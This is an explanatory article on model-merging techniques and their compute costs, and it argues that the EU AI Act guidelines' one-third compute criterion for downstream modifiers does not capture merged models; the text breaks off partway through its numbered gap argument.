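# Model merging and AI rules that depend on how much compute a modification used

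## Why AI rules count computing power

Model merging combines several artificial intelligence (AI) models into one by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside them, which takes almost no computing power. This makes it a poor fit for European Union rules, because regulators there use computing power to identify the models that need close attention and to help decide who is responsible for a model after someone has changed it.

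An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement called its architecture. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses its weights to predict the next token. Before training, the weights are close to random and the predictions are useless. During training, a computer feeds the model a very large amount of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy of them can run or modify the model.

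Few developers train a model from scratch. A model gets its general abilities from pre-training, the first and largest training run. Most later work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data or rewards, for example to make it better at answering medical questions or writing code. If several fine-tuned versions come from the same model, that model is their base model. The versions usually keep the base model's architecture, so their weights correspond one to one and developers can average or add them.

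Doing any of this requires access to the weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell answers through an interface. Others release open weights, which means they publish the files for anyone to download. People who download them can fine-tune the model, combine it with others and upload the result without asking, and the original developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

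### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. It is the total number of operations used in training, not the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that rate for a week, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

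Two methods of estimation are in common use, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they actually reached. The other method works from the design of the model. For large language models of the usual type the approximation is

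C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the computer works backwards through the network to find the correction for each weight.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model on the same list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to training compute. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in such estimates, which is small compared with the factors of ten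 that separate one legal category from the next.

Sources disagree somewhat about which operations to count. A recital of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before release. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because many parties fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to measure and report compute each time. They also point out that fine-tuning adds little to the total. It usually took around 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used twice as much as its pre-training. These figures date from 2024, and the European Commission expects the compute used for modifications to grow.

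### Why lawmakers settled on compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models need a way to identify them, but capability is hard to define. The European Commission considered it unfeasible to list precisely the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many companies must work out whether the law applies to them. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number, and the developer already has most of the information needed to calculate it.

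Training compute is useful as much for being known early as for being simple. Developers reserve chips and plan their data long before a large run begins, so they can estimate compute in advance, whereas a test of abilities needs at least a partly trained model. The Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate the total before pre-training starts, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the relevant threshold. Heim and Koessler note that early warning also allows a developer to have strong security in place during the run, when the weights might already be worth stealing.

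Counting compute is useful only if compute is connected to what models can do. The evidence for a connection comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have measured across many training runs. As training compute increases, a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls fairly predictably. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and their failures also do more harm because people use them more widely and rely on them more heavily.

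Models that take more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 7 million dollars and a run of 10^26 FLOP about 70 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a much higher figure for 10^25 FLOP, tens of millions of euros. Much of the gap probably arises because Heim and Koessler count only chip rental for the final run, not staff, and use a rental rate they call rather optimistic. Either sum is beyond most university groups and hobbyists. But the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller firms.

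Heim and Koessler make two further points in favour of compute. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. The measure is also hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts the compute of a training run generally ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test with little loss of real ability. This second argument is sound for a developer who trains from scratch with a given method, but it is much weaker for someone who starts with weights that someone else has trained, since most of the capability is already in place before that person's own compute count begins.

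### A crude proxy and a first filter

Even its defenders consider training compute an imprecise measure. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria. Heim and Koessler call it "very crude" as a guide to risk. They reason that compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each only loosely. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability has seemed to jump while the loss fell smoothly. The link between capability and risk is the weakest, because the harm a model can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well hospitals, banks or governments can withstand an attack.

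The relation between compute and ability also changes over time, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. A threshold that identified the most capable models when lawmakers wrote it will in time miss models of equal ability. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might go out of date quickly for reasons like this. Heim and Koessler accept that the link will weaken but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

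Changes made after pre-training pose a different difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Since fine-tuning usually uses only 1 per cent as much compute as training, this suggests that the compute spent on a late change is a poor guide to its effect. Heim and Koessler take the estimates as a reason to set thresholds with the enhanced model in mind, but they do not draw that conclusion about modifications. They also doubt that such enhancements could lift a model past others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

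They respond to these weaknesses by proposing that a compute threshold serve as an initial filter, separating the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly do not. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, not the compute figure, should then determine which protective measures the developer must keep, apart from a few precautions in the meantime. Regulators in other fields use thresholds similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

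If a first filter stops a harmless model, later tests can clear it, at some cost to the developer, but a dangerous model that passes the filter gets no further tests unless somebody has another reason to look. Under a recital of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a rather higher standard than Heim and Koessler think compute can meet.

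### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for finished AI systems and for the models inside them. The lower of its two tiers for models covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines by their significant generality and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Act's definition includes no numerical threshold, but under the Commission's guidelines, a model is likely to qualify if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data.

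The criterion is only indicative, and a model's actual capabilities can override it. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the tier even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can fall inside it. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

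The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That threshold remains in the text as amended to 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. A developer can challenge the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but a promise of good protective measures does not count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act thus comes close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and designation can cover some of the models that the filter would miss.

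The duties fall on the provider: whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away does not change this, and a first upload to a public repository can count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what every provider must do:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results, ready for the authorities on request;
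- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A model with open weights is not exempt if, for example, its licence forbids commercial use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt under any licence.

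Article 55 adds duties for the upper tier, models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattack. These duties last as long as the model is in development or use, so a single round of tests before release is not enough.

All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover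 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the limit for a small company or a lone developer is 15 million euros.

It therefore matters who counts as the provider, which is less obvious once several people have modified a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a person who downloads an open-weight model and changes it does not automatically take on a provider's obligations. To decide whether a change is large enough to make that person a provider, the Commission again uses compute, comparing the operations used for the modification with those used for the original model. This comparison makes sense when people change models by training them further, because a longer run on more data usually alters a model more. It is less clear how a rule based on compute should assign responsibility for a change that uses almost none.

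## How models are merged and what it costs

Weight merging combines the weights of several parent models, position by position, into one merged model, with little or no further training. The simplest method averages the parents' weights at each position. For example, if two parents have the values 0.4 and 0.6 at the same position, the merged model has 0.5 there. This does not require the parents' training data.

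Most other ways to combine the abilities of several models take more compute or storage than merging. A developer can fine-tune one model on all the parents' training data, if that data is available. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The two can have quite different architectures, but the student still has to be trained. An ensemble needs no training, but it runs every model on each input and combines their predictions, so running three models takes about three times as much compute as running one. Routing takes less compute to run than an ensemble because a small program sends each input to whichever model suits it, but the developer still has to store all the models and often has to train the router. A merged model normally has as many weights as one parent and takes no longer to run, according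 to *Model Merging — a biased overview*, a researcher's online introduction to the subject.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea of merging to two findings from 2018. One group discovered curved paths of low error between separately trained networks. Another found that averaging snapshots from a single training run produced a model that performed better on new data. Interest spread much more widely once developers had published many fine-tuned versions of the same few open-weight models.

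### Why averaged weights still work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a working model, and the usual explanation is geometric. Every possible setting of the weights is a point on a landscape, where height is the model's loss. Pre-training moves the model a long way downhill into a broad, low region called a basin, and fine-tuning moves it a short distance further. Two models fine-tuned from the same base therefore tend to end up in the same basin, where the points between them, including their average, also have low loss.

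Researchers check this by measuring the loss along the straight line from one model to the other. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the full sets of weights of the two models, the points on the line are

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₁ + α × θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1

and the loss barrier is

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (loss of the worse parent)

When the barrier is close to zero, no mixture of the two models is noticeably worse than the worse parent, a property called linear mode connectivity. The average can be far worse than either parent when the barrier is high.

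Song and Zheng also give an upper limit on the damage at the halfway point:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (S / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents, and S measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Halving the distance cuts the possible damage to a quarter, which helps explain why models that fine-tuning has moved only slightly are good candidates for merging. The formula covers only the worst case, so two distant parents can still merge well if the loss surface between them is flat.

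A shared base also helps to line up the units of the models being merged. Units are the parts of a layer that each compute one intermediate quantity, and their order within the layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units, one active on French text and the other on numbers. A second network could produce the same outputs with the two units swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights would then blend the French unit with the number unit in both positions, leaving two copies of a useless mixture. A layer with n units has n! possible orderings, so two networks that started from different random weights will practically never share one. Models fine-tuned from one base inherit its ordering, and the unit in each position keeps roughly the same function.

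This is why plain averaging usually fails badly when the parents have different bases, even if both parents are good. If the architectures match, an algorithm can search for the reordering of one network's units that best fits the other before the two are averaged. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) reports that models aligned this way interfere with each other much less. It also cites an argument that the alignment works well only in networks with normalisation layers, which keep the size of the internal signals steady.

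If the parents have different architectures, their weights do not correspond at all, and the developer first has to convert the parents to a common architecture. Yang and colleagues describe how FuseChat's developers used distillation to bring parents of different designs and sizes into the architecture of one of them, OpenChat-3.5-7B, before merging. This conversion is a training run, so merging across architectures takes more compute than merging siblings, which takes almost none.

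Most people who merge models avoid the problem by choosing models fine-tuned from the same base. *Model Merging* (2026) treats a common base as a requirement, and its experiments use 27 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Mistral-7B. A common base does not guarantee success, however. Song and Zheng add that the parents' training settings should be similar, because very different settings can leave the parents in separate low points of the same loss basin. They consider it an open question why a large language model's basin is broad enough to hold so many different specialized models.

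### The main methods

Plain averaging of N parents is

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

A weighted version gives each parent its own share, and the shares add up to 1. Wortsman and colleagues, who named such averages "model soups" in 2022, also tried a greedy version, which starts from one model and adds each candidate only if the new average does better on test data kept aside. In their experiments, mostly on image recognition, greedy soups beat both the plain average and the individual models. Other methods set the shares separately for each weight, using an estimate of how strongly each parent's predictions depend on it.

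Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines changes to the base model instead of whole models. The task vector of a parent is its weights minus the weights of the base:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_base

The merged model is the base plus the task vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient λ that the person merging chooses:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i × τ_i

A model with only three weights is enough to show the calculation. Let the base be (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). One parent, fine-tuned for mathematics, has the weights (1.4, 2.0, −0.8), and another, fine-tuned for coding, has (0.9, 2.6, −1.4). Subtracting the base gives the task vectors:

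- mathematics: (0.4, 0.0, 0.2)
- coding: (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4)

With both coefficients at 1, the changes add up to (0.3, 0.6, −0.2), and the merged model is (1.3, 2.6, −1.2). With both at 0.5, the merged model is (1.15, 2.3, −1.1), which is the plain average of the two parents.

Only the coding parent changed the second weight, so with coefficients of 1 the merged model keeps that change in full. The parents changed the third weight in opposite directions. The merged model's weight moves in the coding parent's direction, but only half as far, and the mathematics parent's change is lost. This is called interference, and most later methods are attempts to reduce it. A negative coefficient moves the model away from the result of fine-tuning, and developers have used this to remove something a model had learned.

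TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, deals with interference in stages. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, set them out as follows:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. At each position, find the prevailing sign among the changes that are left, and set any change with the opposite sign to zero.
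3. Add up what remains, divide by the number of parents, multiply by a coefficient λ, and add the result to the base.

In the three-weight example, keeping the two largest changes in each vector removes the coding parent's −0.1. TIES then removes the mathematics parent's 0.2 at the third position, because the coding parent's −0.4 has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. This leaves (0.4, 0, 0) from the mathematics parent and (0, 0.6, −0.4) from the coding parent, which average to (0.2, 0.3, −0.2). With λ = 1, the merged model is (1.2, 2.3, −1.2). Some versions of TIES divide by the number of changes that survive at each position instead of the number of parents, which would double all three averaged changes here.

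DARE, from Yu and colleagues in 2024, drops a share p of the changes at random and enlarges the others to make up for it:

new change = 0 with probability p, otherwise old change / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, a change of 0.6 becomes either 0 or 1.2 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 0.6. With only three weights the result would be unreliable, but over billions of weights the errors largely cancel. The thinned-out task vectors overlap at fewer positions, and the developer can then combine them by task arithmetic or TIES. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expresses these methods as one formula, θ_base + Σ λ_i × f(τ_i). The function f leaves the task vector unchanged in task arithmetic, trims it and resolves sign conflicts in TIES, and drops and rescales its entries in DARE.

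These methods treat every weight separately. Some newer methods treat each layer's weights as a matrix and look for directions, which are patterns of change that involve many weights together. In *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, Wang, Zou and Li (2026) sort the directions into those that all parents use to a similar degree and those that one or two parents dominate. They merge the first group with an existing method such as TIES and add the second group back separately, at an adjustable strength.

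A developer can also stack whole layers taken from different parents. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses this method to combine the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The merged model gets its input stage from the parent that supplies the first block of layers and its output stage from the parent that supplies the second. The merge only copies weights, without averaging, rescaling or training, so it uses no floating-point operations.

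All of these methods require choices, such as the parents, the coefficients, the share of changes to drop or the order of the layers. Some developers let a program make these choices. Akiba and colleagues, for example, used evolutionary search, in which a program generates a batch of merge recipes, builds and tests a model from each, and varies the best recipes to produce the next batch.

### Counting the operations

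The operation counts that follow are illustrations for models with 8 billion weights, not measurements. For each parent, task arithmetic needs three operations per weight: one subtraction to get the task vector, one multiplication by λ, and one addition to the running total. Three parents therefore need nine operations per weight:

9 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^10 FLOP

Training a model of this size takes six operations per weight for each token, or 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP. The merge therefore uses as much compute as training on one and a half tokens. A small fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly seven million times as much as the merge. An Nvidia A100 processor at its peak rate could do the merge's arithmetic in less than a quarter of a millisecond. The actual job takes much longer because the computer has to read four files of about 16 gigabytes each (the base and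 the three parents) and write a fifth.

More elaborate methods need more operations. TIES has to rank the changes by size, but even a full sort needs only about 33 comparisons per weight for each parent, which keeps the total below 10^12 operations. Methods that break each layer's matrix down into directions need more compute, probably on the order of 10^15 FLOP for three parents of this size. That is still hundreds of times less than the small fine-tuning run.

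Memory can limit merging more than arithmetic does. Yang and colleagues list "enormous memory costs" among the weaknesses of current methods, but the memory needed depends a good deal on the software. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit for merging, does not need to hold all the models in memory at once. According to the model card of *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, a merge of 7-billion-weight models, MergeKit can run on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, or with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Arcee AI, which owns MergeKit, also offers a web application that takes a short configuration file, performs the merge and uploads the result to the user's account. A person can therefore make and publish a merged model without owning special hardware.

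The cost rises sharply when a developer searches for a good recipe. Suppose that a program tries 1,000 recipes and tests each merged model on 1,000 prompts, with answers of 500 tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, the tests need

1,000 × 1,000 × 500 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

The thousand merges add about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the total. The whole search uses as much compute as fine-tuning on about 170 million tokens, and would take one A100 seven hours at its peak rate, or a good deal longer in practice. Testing on 100 prompts instead of 1,000 cuts the compute to a tenth. The compute behind a merged model therefore depends almost entirely on how much testing the developer did to choose the recipe, and on whether anyone counts that testing as part of the change.

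### How common merged models are

Most open-weight models, including merged ones, are on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, but a precise count of merges is hard to find. Ma and colleagues say there are "tens of thousands" on public hubs but give no source. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derived model. The two statements are compatible, since even 90,000 merges would be less than 5 per cent of the models examined.

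The true number is probably higher than the records suggest. Laufer and colleagues could count only the family relations that uploaders had logged, and about a third of the models had no descriptive page. Another dataset, *hf derivatives monthly*, is clearly incomplete. It ranks 20 organisations by the number of models that others have derived from theirs, and lists 134,553 derivatives for the Qwen family. About 94,000 of these are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and 29,000 are fine-tuned versions. The dataset lists no merges for any of the 20 organisations. This is almost certainly because of how it sorts models, since one user's collection of experimental merges has 1,292 entries.

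Public hubs also don't show merging done inside companies. *Model Merging — a biased overview* mentions that ByteDance found merging useful during pre-training and that Cohere reported good results from merging for its Command A model. A company that merges its own intermediate versions before release publishes only the result, so outsiders may not know that a merge took place.

Merges also complicate the record of who built on whose work. A fine-tuned model usually has one parent, so its ancestry is a single line back to a base model, while a merge can join several lines. Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network if merging becomes more popular.

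### What merging does well and badly

Merging is good at combining several specialities in one model, usually with some loss in each. Wang and colleagues measured this loss by scoring merged models on their parent models' tasks, with each parent's own score set at 100. The language-model parents specialised in areas such as code, mathematics and work in several languages. Plain task arithmetic kept 93.7 per cent of the specialists' performance on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 92 to 94 per cent on two Gemma models, but only 69.6 per cent on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Their own method raised the score in 42 of 44 combinations of base model and merging rule, across language models and image and text classifiers, but it did not improve the 69.6 per cent result.

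Song and Zheng observe that larger models seem to merge better, though nobody has properly explained why. The Llama results fit that pattern, but the Gemma model with 2 billion weights kept slightly more than the one with 9 billion. Yang and colleagues report that the gap between a merged model and separate specialists grows considerably as the number of tasks increases.

It is harder to say whether merging can produce a model better than all of its parents. Song and Zheng point to merged models that have reached the top of public leaderboards. Hitit and colleagues ran a more systematic test on models they had not selected to fit together. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random groups of 2 to 12 versions using six methods. They scored the merged models on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

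Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Its merges beat the base model about half the time with two parents and every time with six or more. The gains were small, averaging about one percentage point with all 12 parents. For three of the four base models, merges of four or more parents also beat the best single parent on average. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where one parent was unusually strong and no merge of four or more matched it. Only a quarter of the individual parents had beaten their own base model, so the gain did not come simply from including a few strong ones.

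The more sophisticated methods did worse. TIES scored close to the base model, partly because of its settings. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest tenth of each parent's changes and multiplied the result by 0.1, values they had chosen in earlier tuning, so the merged model barely moved from the base. Two of the methods that work with directions made the model worse, and one of them lost more than five points on average with 12 parents. These methods moved the weights several times further from the base than the others did, which Hitit and colleagues think carried the models out of the low-loss basin.

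These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that performance falls further as more specialists are merged, because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues scored merged models on what each parent had specialised in. Hitit and colleagues used benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning that include no coding tasks, so a merge could lose much of a coding parent's skill without a visible drop in its score. The small average gains they found are also weak evidence about whether a merge can combine particular skills into something new.

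There is still no reliable way to predict from the parents' weights alone whether a merge will work, though Song and Zheng describe attempts that use the angles between task vectors and the sizes of the weight changes. A developer who wants to know what a merged model can do therefore has to build and test it, and testing costs far more than merging.

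## The one-third rule applied to a merge

Anyone who merges open-weight models and publishes the result in the European Union has to work out whether doing so makes them a provider under the AI Act. One of the Act's recitals says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but none of its articles states how large a modification has to be before the person who made it takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission answered this question in paragraphs 60 to 71 of the guidelines it issued on 18 July 2025.

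### Significant change and the one-third criterion

Under the Commission's test in paragraph 62, a downstream modifier (a party that changes a model someone else has placed on the market) takes on the provider's role only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission does not define "significant" or specify how to measure it.

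Instead, paragraph 63 has an indicative criterion that a modifier can check with a calculation:

modification compute > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

Some modifiers will not know the original model's training compute, for example because the provider has not disclosed it, and will be unable to estimate it. Paragraph 64 gives them a substitute for the one-third trigger. If the original is a systemic-risk model, they use a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, they use a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22. A model usually belongs to one of these tiers because its training compute exceeds the tier's threshold, so the substitute is normally lower than the true trigger and gives the modifier no advantage.

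Under paragraph 68, a modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data they used for it. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes under paragraphs 70 and 71 that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic-risk models.

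A plain merge uses no training data, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary would have nothing to cover. If the merged model also has open weights and a free licence, the documentation duties don't apply either. Someone who merged three ordinary open models would therefore have almost no duties, even if they counted as the provider. If the models were systemic-risk models, the provider would have to evaluate the merged model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

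(Some cross-references inside the guidelines are three paragraphs off. Paragraph 63, for instance, points to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the definition is in paragraph 118.)

### Why the Commission set a high bar

In paragraph 65, the Commission says it expects a model to change significantly when someone modifies it with this much compute. Authorities, and companies that build on the model, may need to know about such a change. The modifier will probably also have used a lot of new data, which raises questions about copyright. For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how a modification of this size would change the risk.

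The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one. Paragraph 66 bases this reasoning on the observation that "modifications typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data", which is true of fine-tuning but not of merging.

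In paragraph 67, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking", since modifications may use more compute in the future. In its FAQ, the Commission says it deliberately set a high threshold to support innovation, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. This concern is reasonable, since a low threshold could have turned a very large number of hobbyists and small firms into providers.

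### What changed from the draft

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published a draft for consultation on 22 April 2025. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, set the limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of the threshold for counting as one, regardless of the original model's compute. It put that threshold at 10^22 FLOP, so the limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For systemic-risk models, the limit was a third of 10^25 FLOP. The final text kept the one-third fraction but raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold and tied the limit for modifications to the original model's compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, incorrectly describes the threshold as the same in both.

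The draft also had a second route into the upper tier, for cases where the original model was below 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, its compute. If the original compute and the modification compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would have presumed that the modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model. It reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, so somebody had to assess the modified version. The final version's section on modifiers has no such route.

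Two other changes affect how strictly to read the rule. Under the draft, a modifier who exceeded the limit was "presumed to be the provider". The final text calls the limit an indicative criterion, which leaves somewhat more room for judgement. In the draft, the AI Office also wrote that it assumed, as of April 2025, that no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. It gave no evidence for this, and the final guidelines omit the sentence.

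### Mentions of merging, and revisions since

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission lists "merging of model weights", along with distillation and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. To resolve this, it treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that merges its own checkpoints before or after release does not create a new model. The Commission adds that "different considerations apply" when another party makes the change, and refers to the section on downstream modifiers.

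That section does not mention merging. The only other relevant passage is paragraph 121, in the annex on counting compute, under which developers should include the compute used to produce the weights being combined when they estimate a merged model's cumulative compute. The corresponding passage of the draft referred only to combining "a number of smaller models" and to reusing existing parameters, so between April and July the Commission added the explicit reference to merging. It did not explain how the one-third criterion applies to a merge.

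There is no good evidence that the Commission has revised the rule since. On 1 May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 text and reports no new rule for modifiers, so the dates are probably mistakes. It also lists amendments to the AI Act from the Digital Omnibus, a package that took effect on 27 July 2026, and none of those listed concerns downstream modifiers.

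The AI Office has added a further set of questions and answers. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a short undated report, part of it explains how obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. Operational control isn't measured in compute, so this could point to a more flexible approach, but the report gives no details.

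### The numbers for an 8-billion-weight model

Take a model with 8 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

and the one-third trigger is therefore 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. One Nvidia A100 processor running at its peak rate would need about 24 years to perform that many operations. A modifier who fine-tuned the model would have to use 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

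The table compares this trigger with the costs of merging three fine-tuned versions of the model, and with two other jobs for scale.

| Change to the model | Compute (FLOP) | Trigger divided by compute | Orders of magnitude below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge by task arithmetic | 7 × 10^10 | 3 trillion | 12.5 |
| Merge by TIES | under 10^12 | over 200 billion | over 11 |
| Merge by a method that uses directions | about 10^15 | about 200 million | about 8 |
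| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 500,000 | 5.7 |
| Search over 1,000 merge recipes | 8 × 10^18 | 30,000 | 4.5 |

The result for task arithmetic does not depend on the size of the model. With P weights, N parents and D training tokens, the merge takes 3 × N × P operations, and the trigger is a third of 6 × P × D, or 2 × P × D. Dividing one by the other gives

trigger / merge = 2D / 3N

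The number of weights cancels out of the comparison. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to merge 10 trillion parents to reach the one-third threshold. If the person merging had no way to know or estimate the original's compute, the fallback limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still more than 11 orders of magnitude above the merge's compute. Under the April draft, the fallback limit would have been 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 10 orders of magnitude above it.

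A merge has several parents, but the guidelines refer to "the original model" in the singular, so it is unclear which model's compute to use in the calculation. The choice hardly matters in this example because all three parents come from the same base, and fine-tuning usually adds very little to its compute.

It is also unclear whether the search for a recipe counts. For models below the systemic-risk tier, paragraph 118 of the guidelines defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Testing a candidate merge updates no weights and only helps the developer choose between candidates, so the search probably does not count. For systemic-risk models, the definition is broader and covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Paragraph 122 excludes purely diagnostic evaluations, but paragraph 120 includes compute used to generate synthetic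 data that the developer discards when selecting the best samples. Testing a thousand merges to keep one seems closer to the second case. Even if the whole search counted, it would have to cover about 30 million recipes for the 8-billion-weight model, with the same amount of testing for each, to reach the trigger.

### The gap argument

With these figures, the case that the one-third criterion has a gap takes only a few steps:

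1. The criterion measures the compute that someone used for a modification.
2. Merging uses almost no compute.
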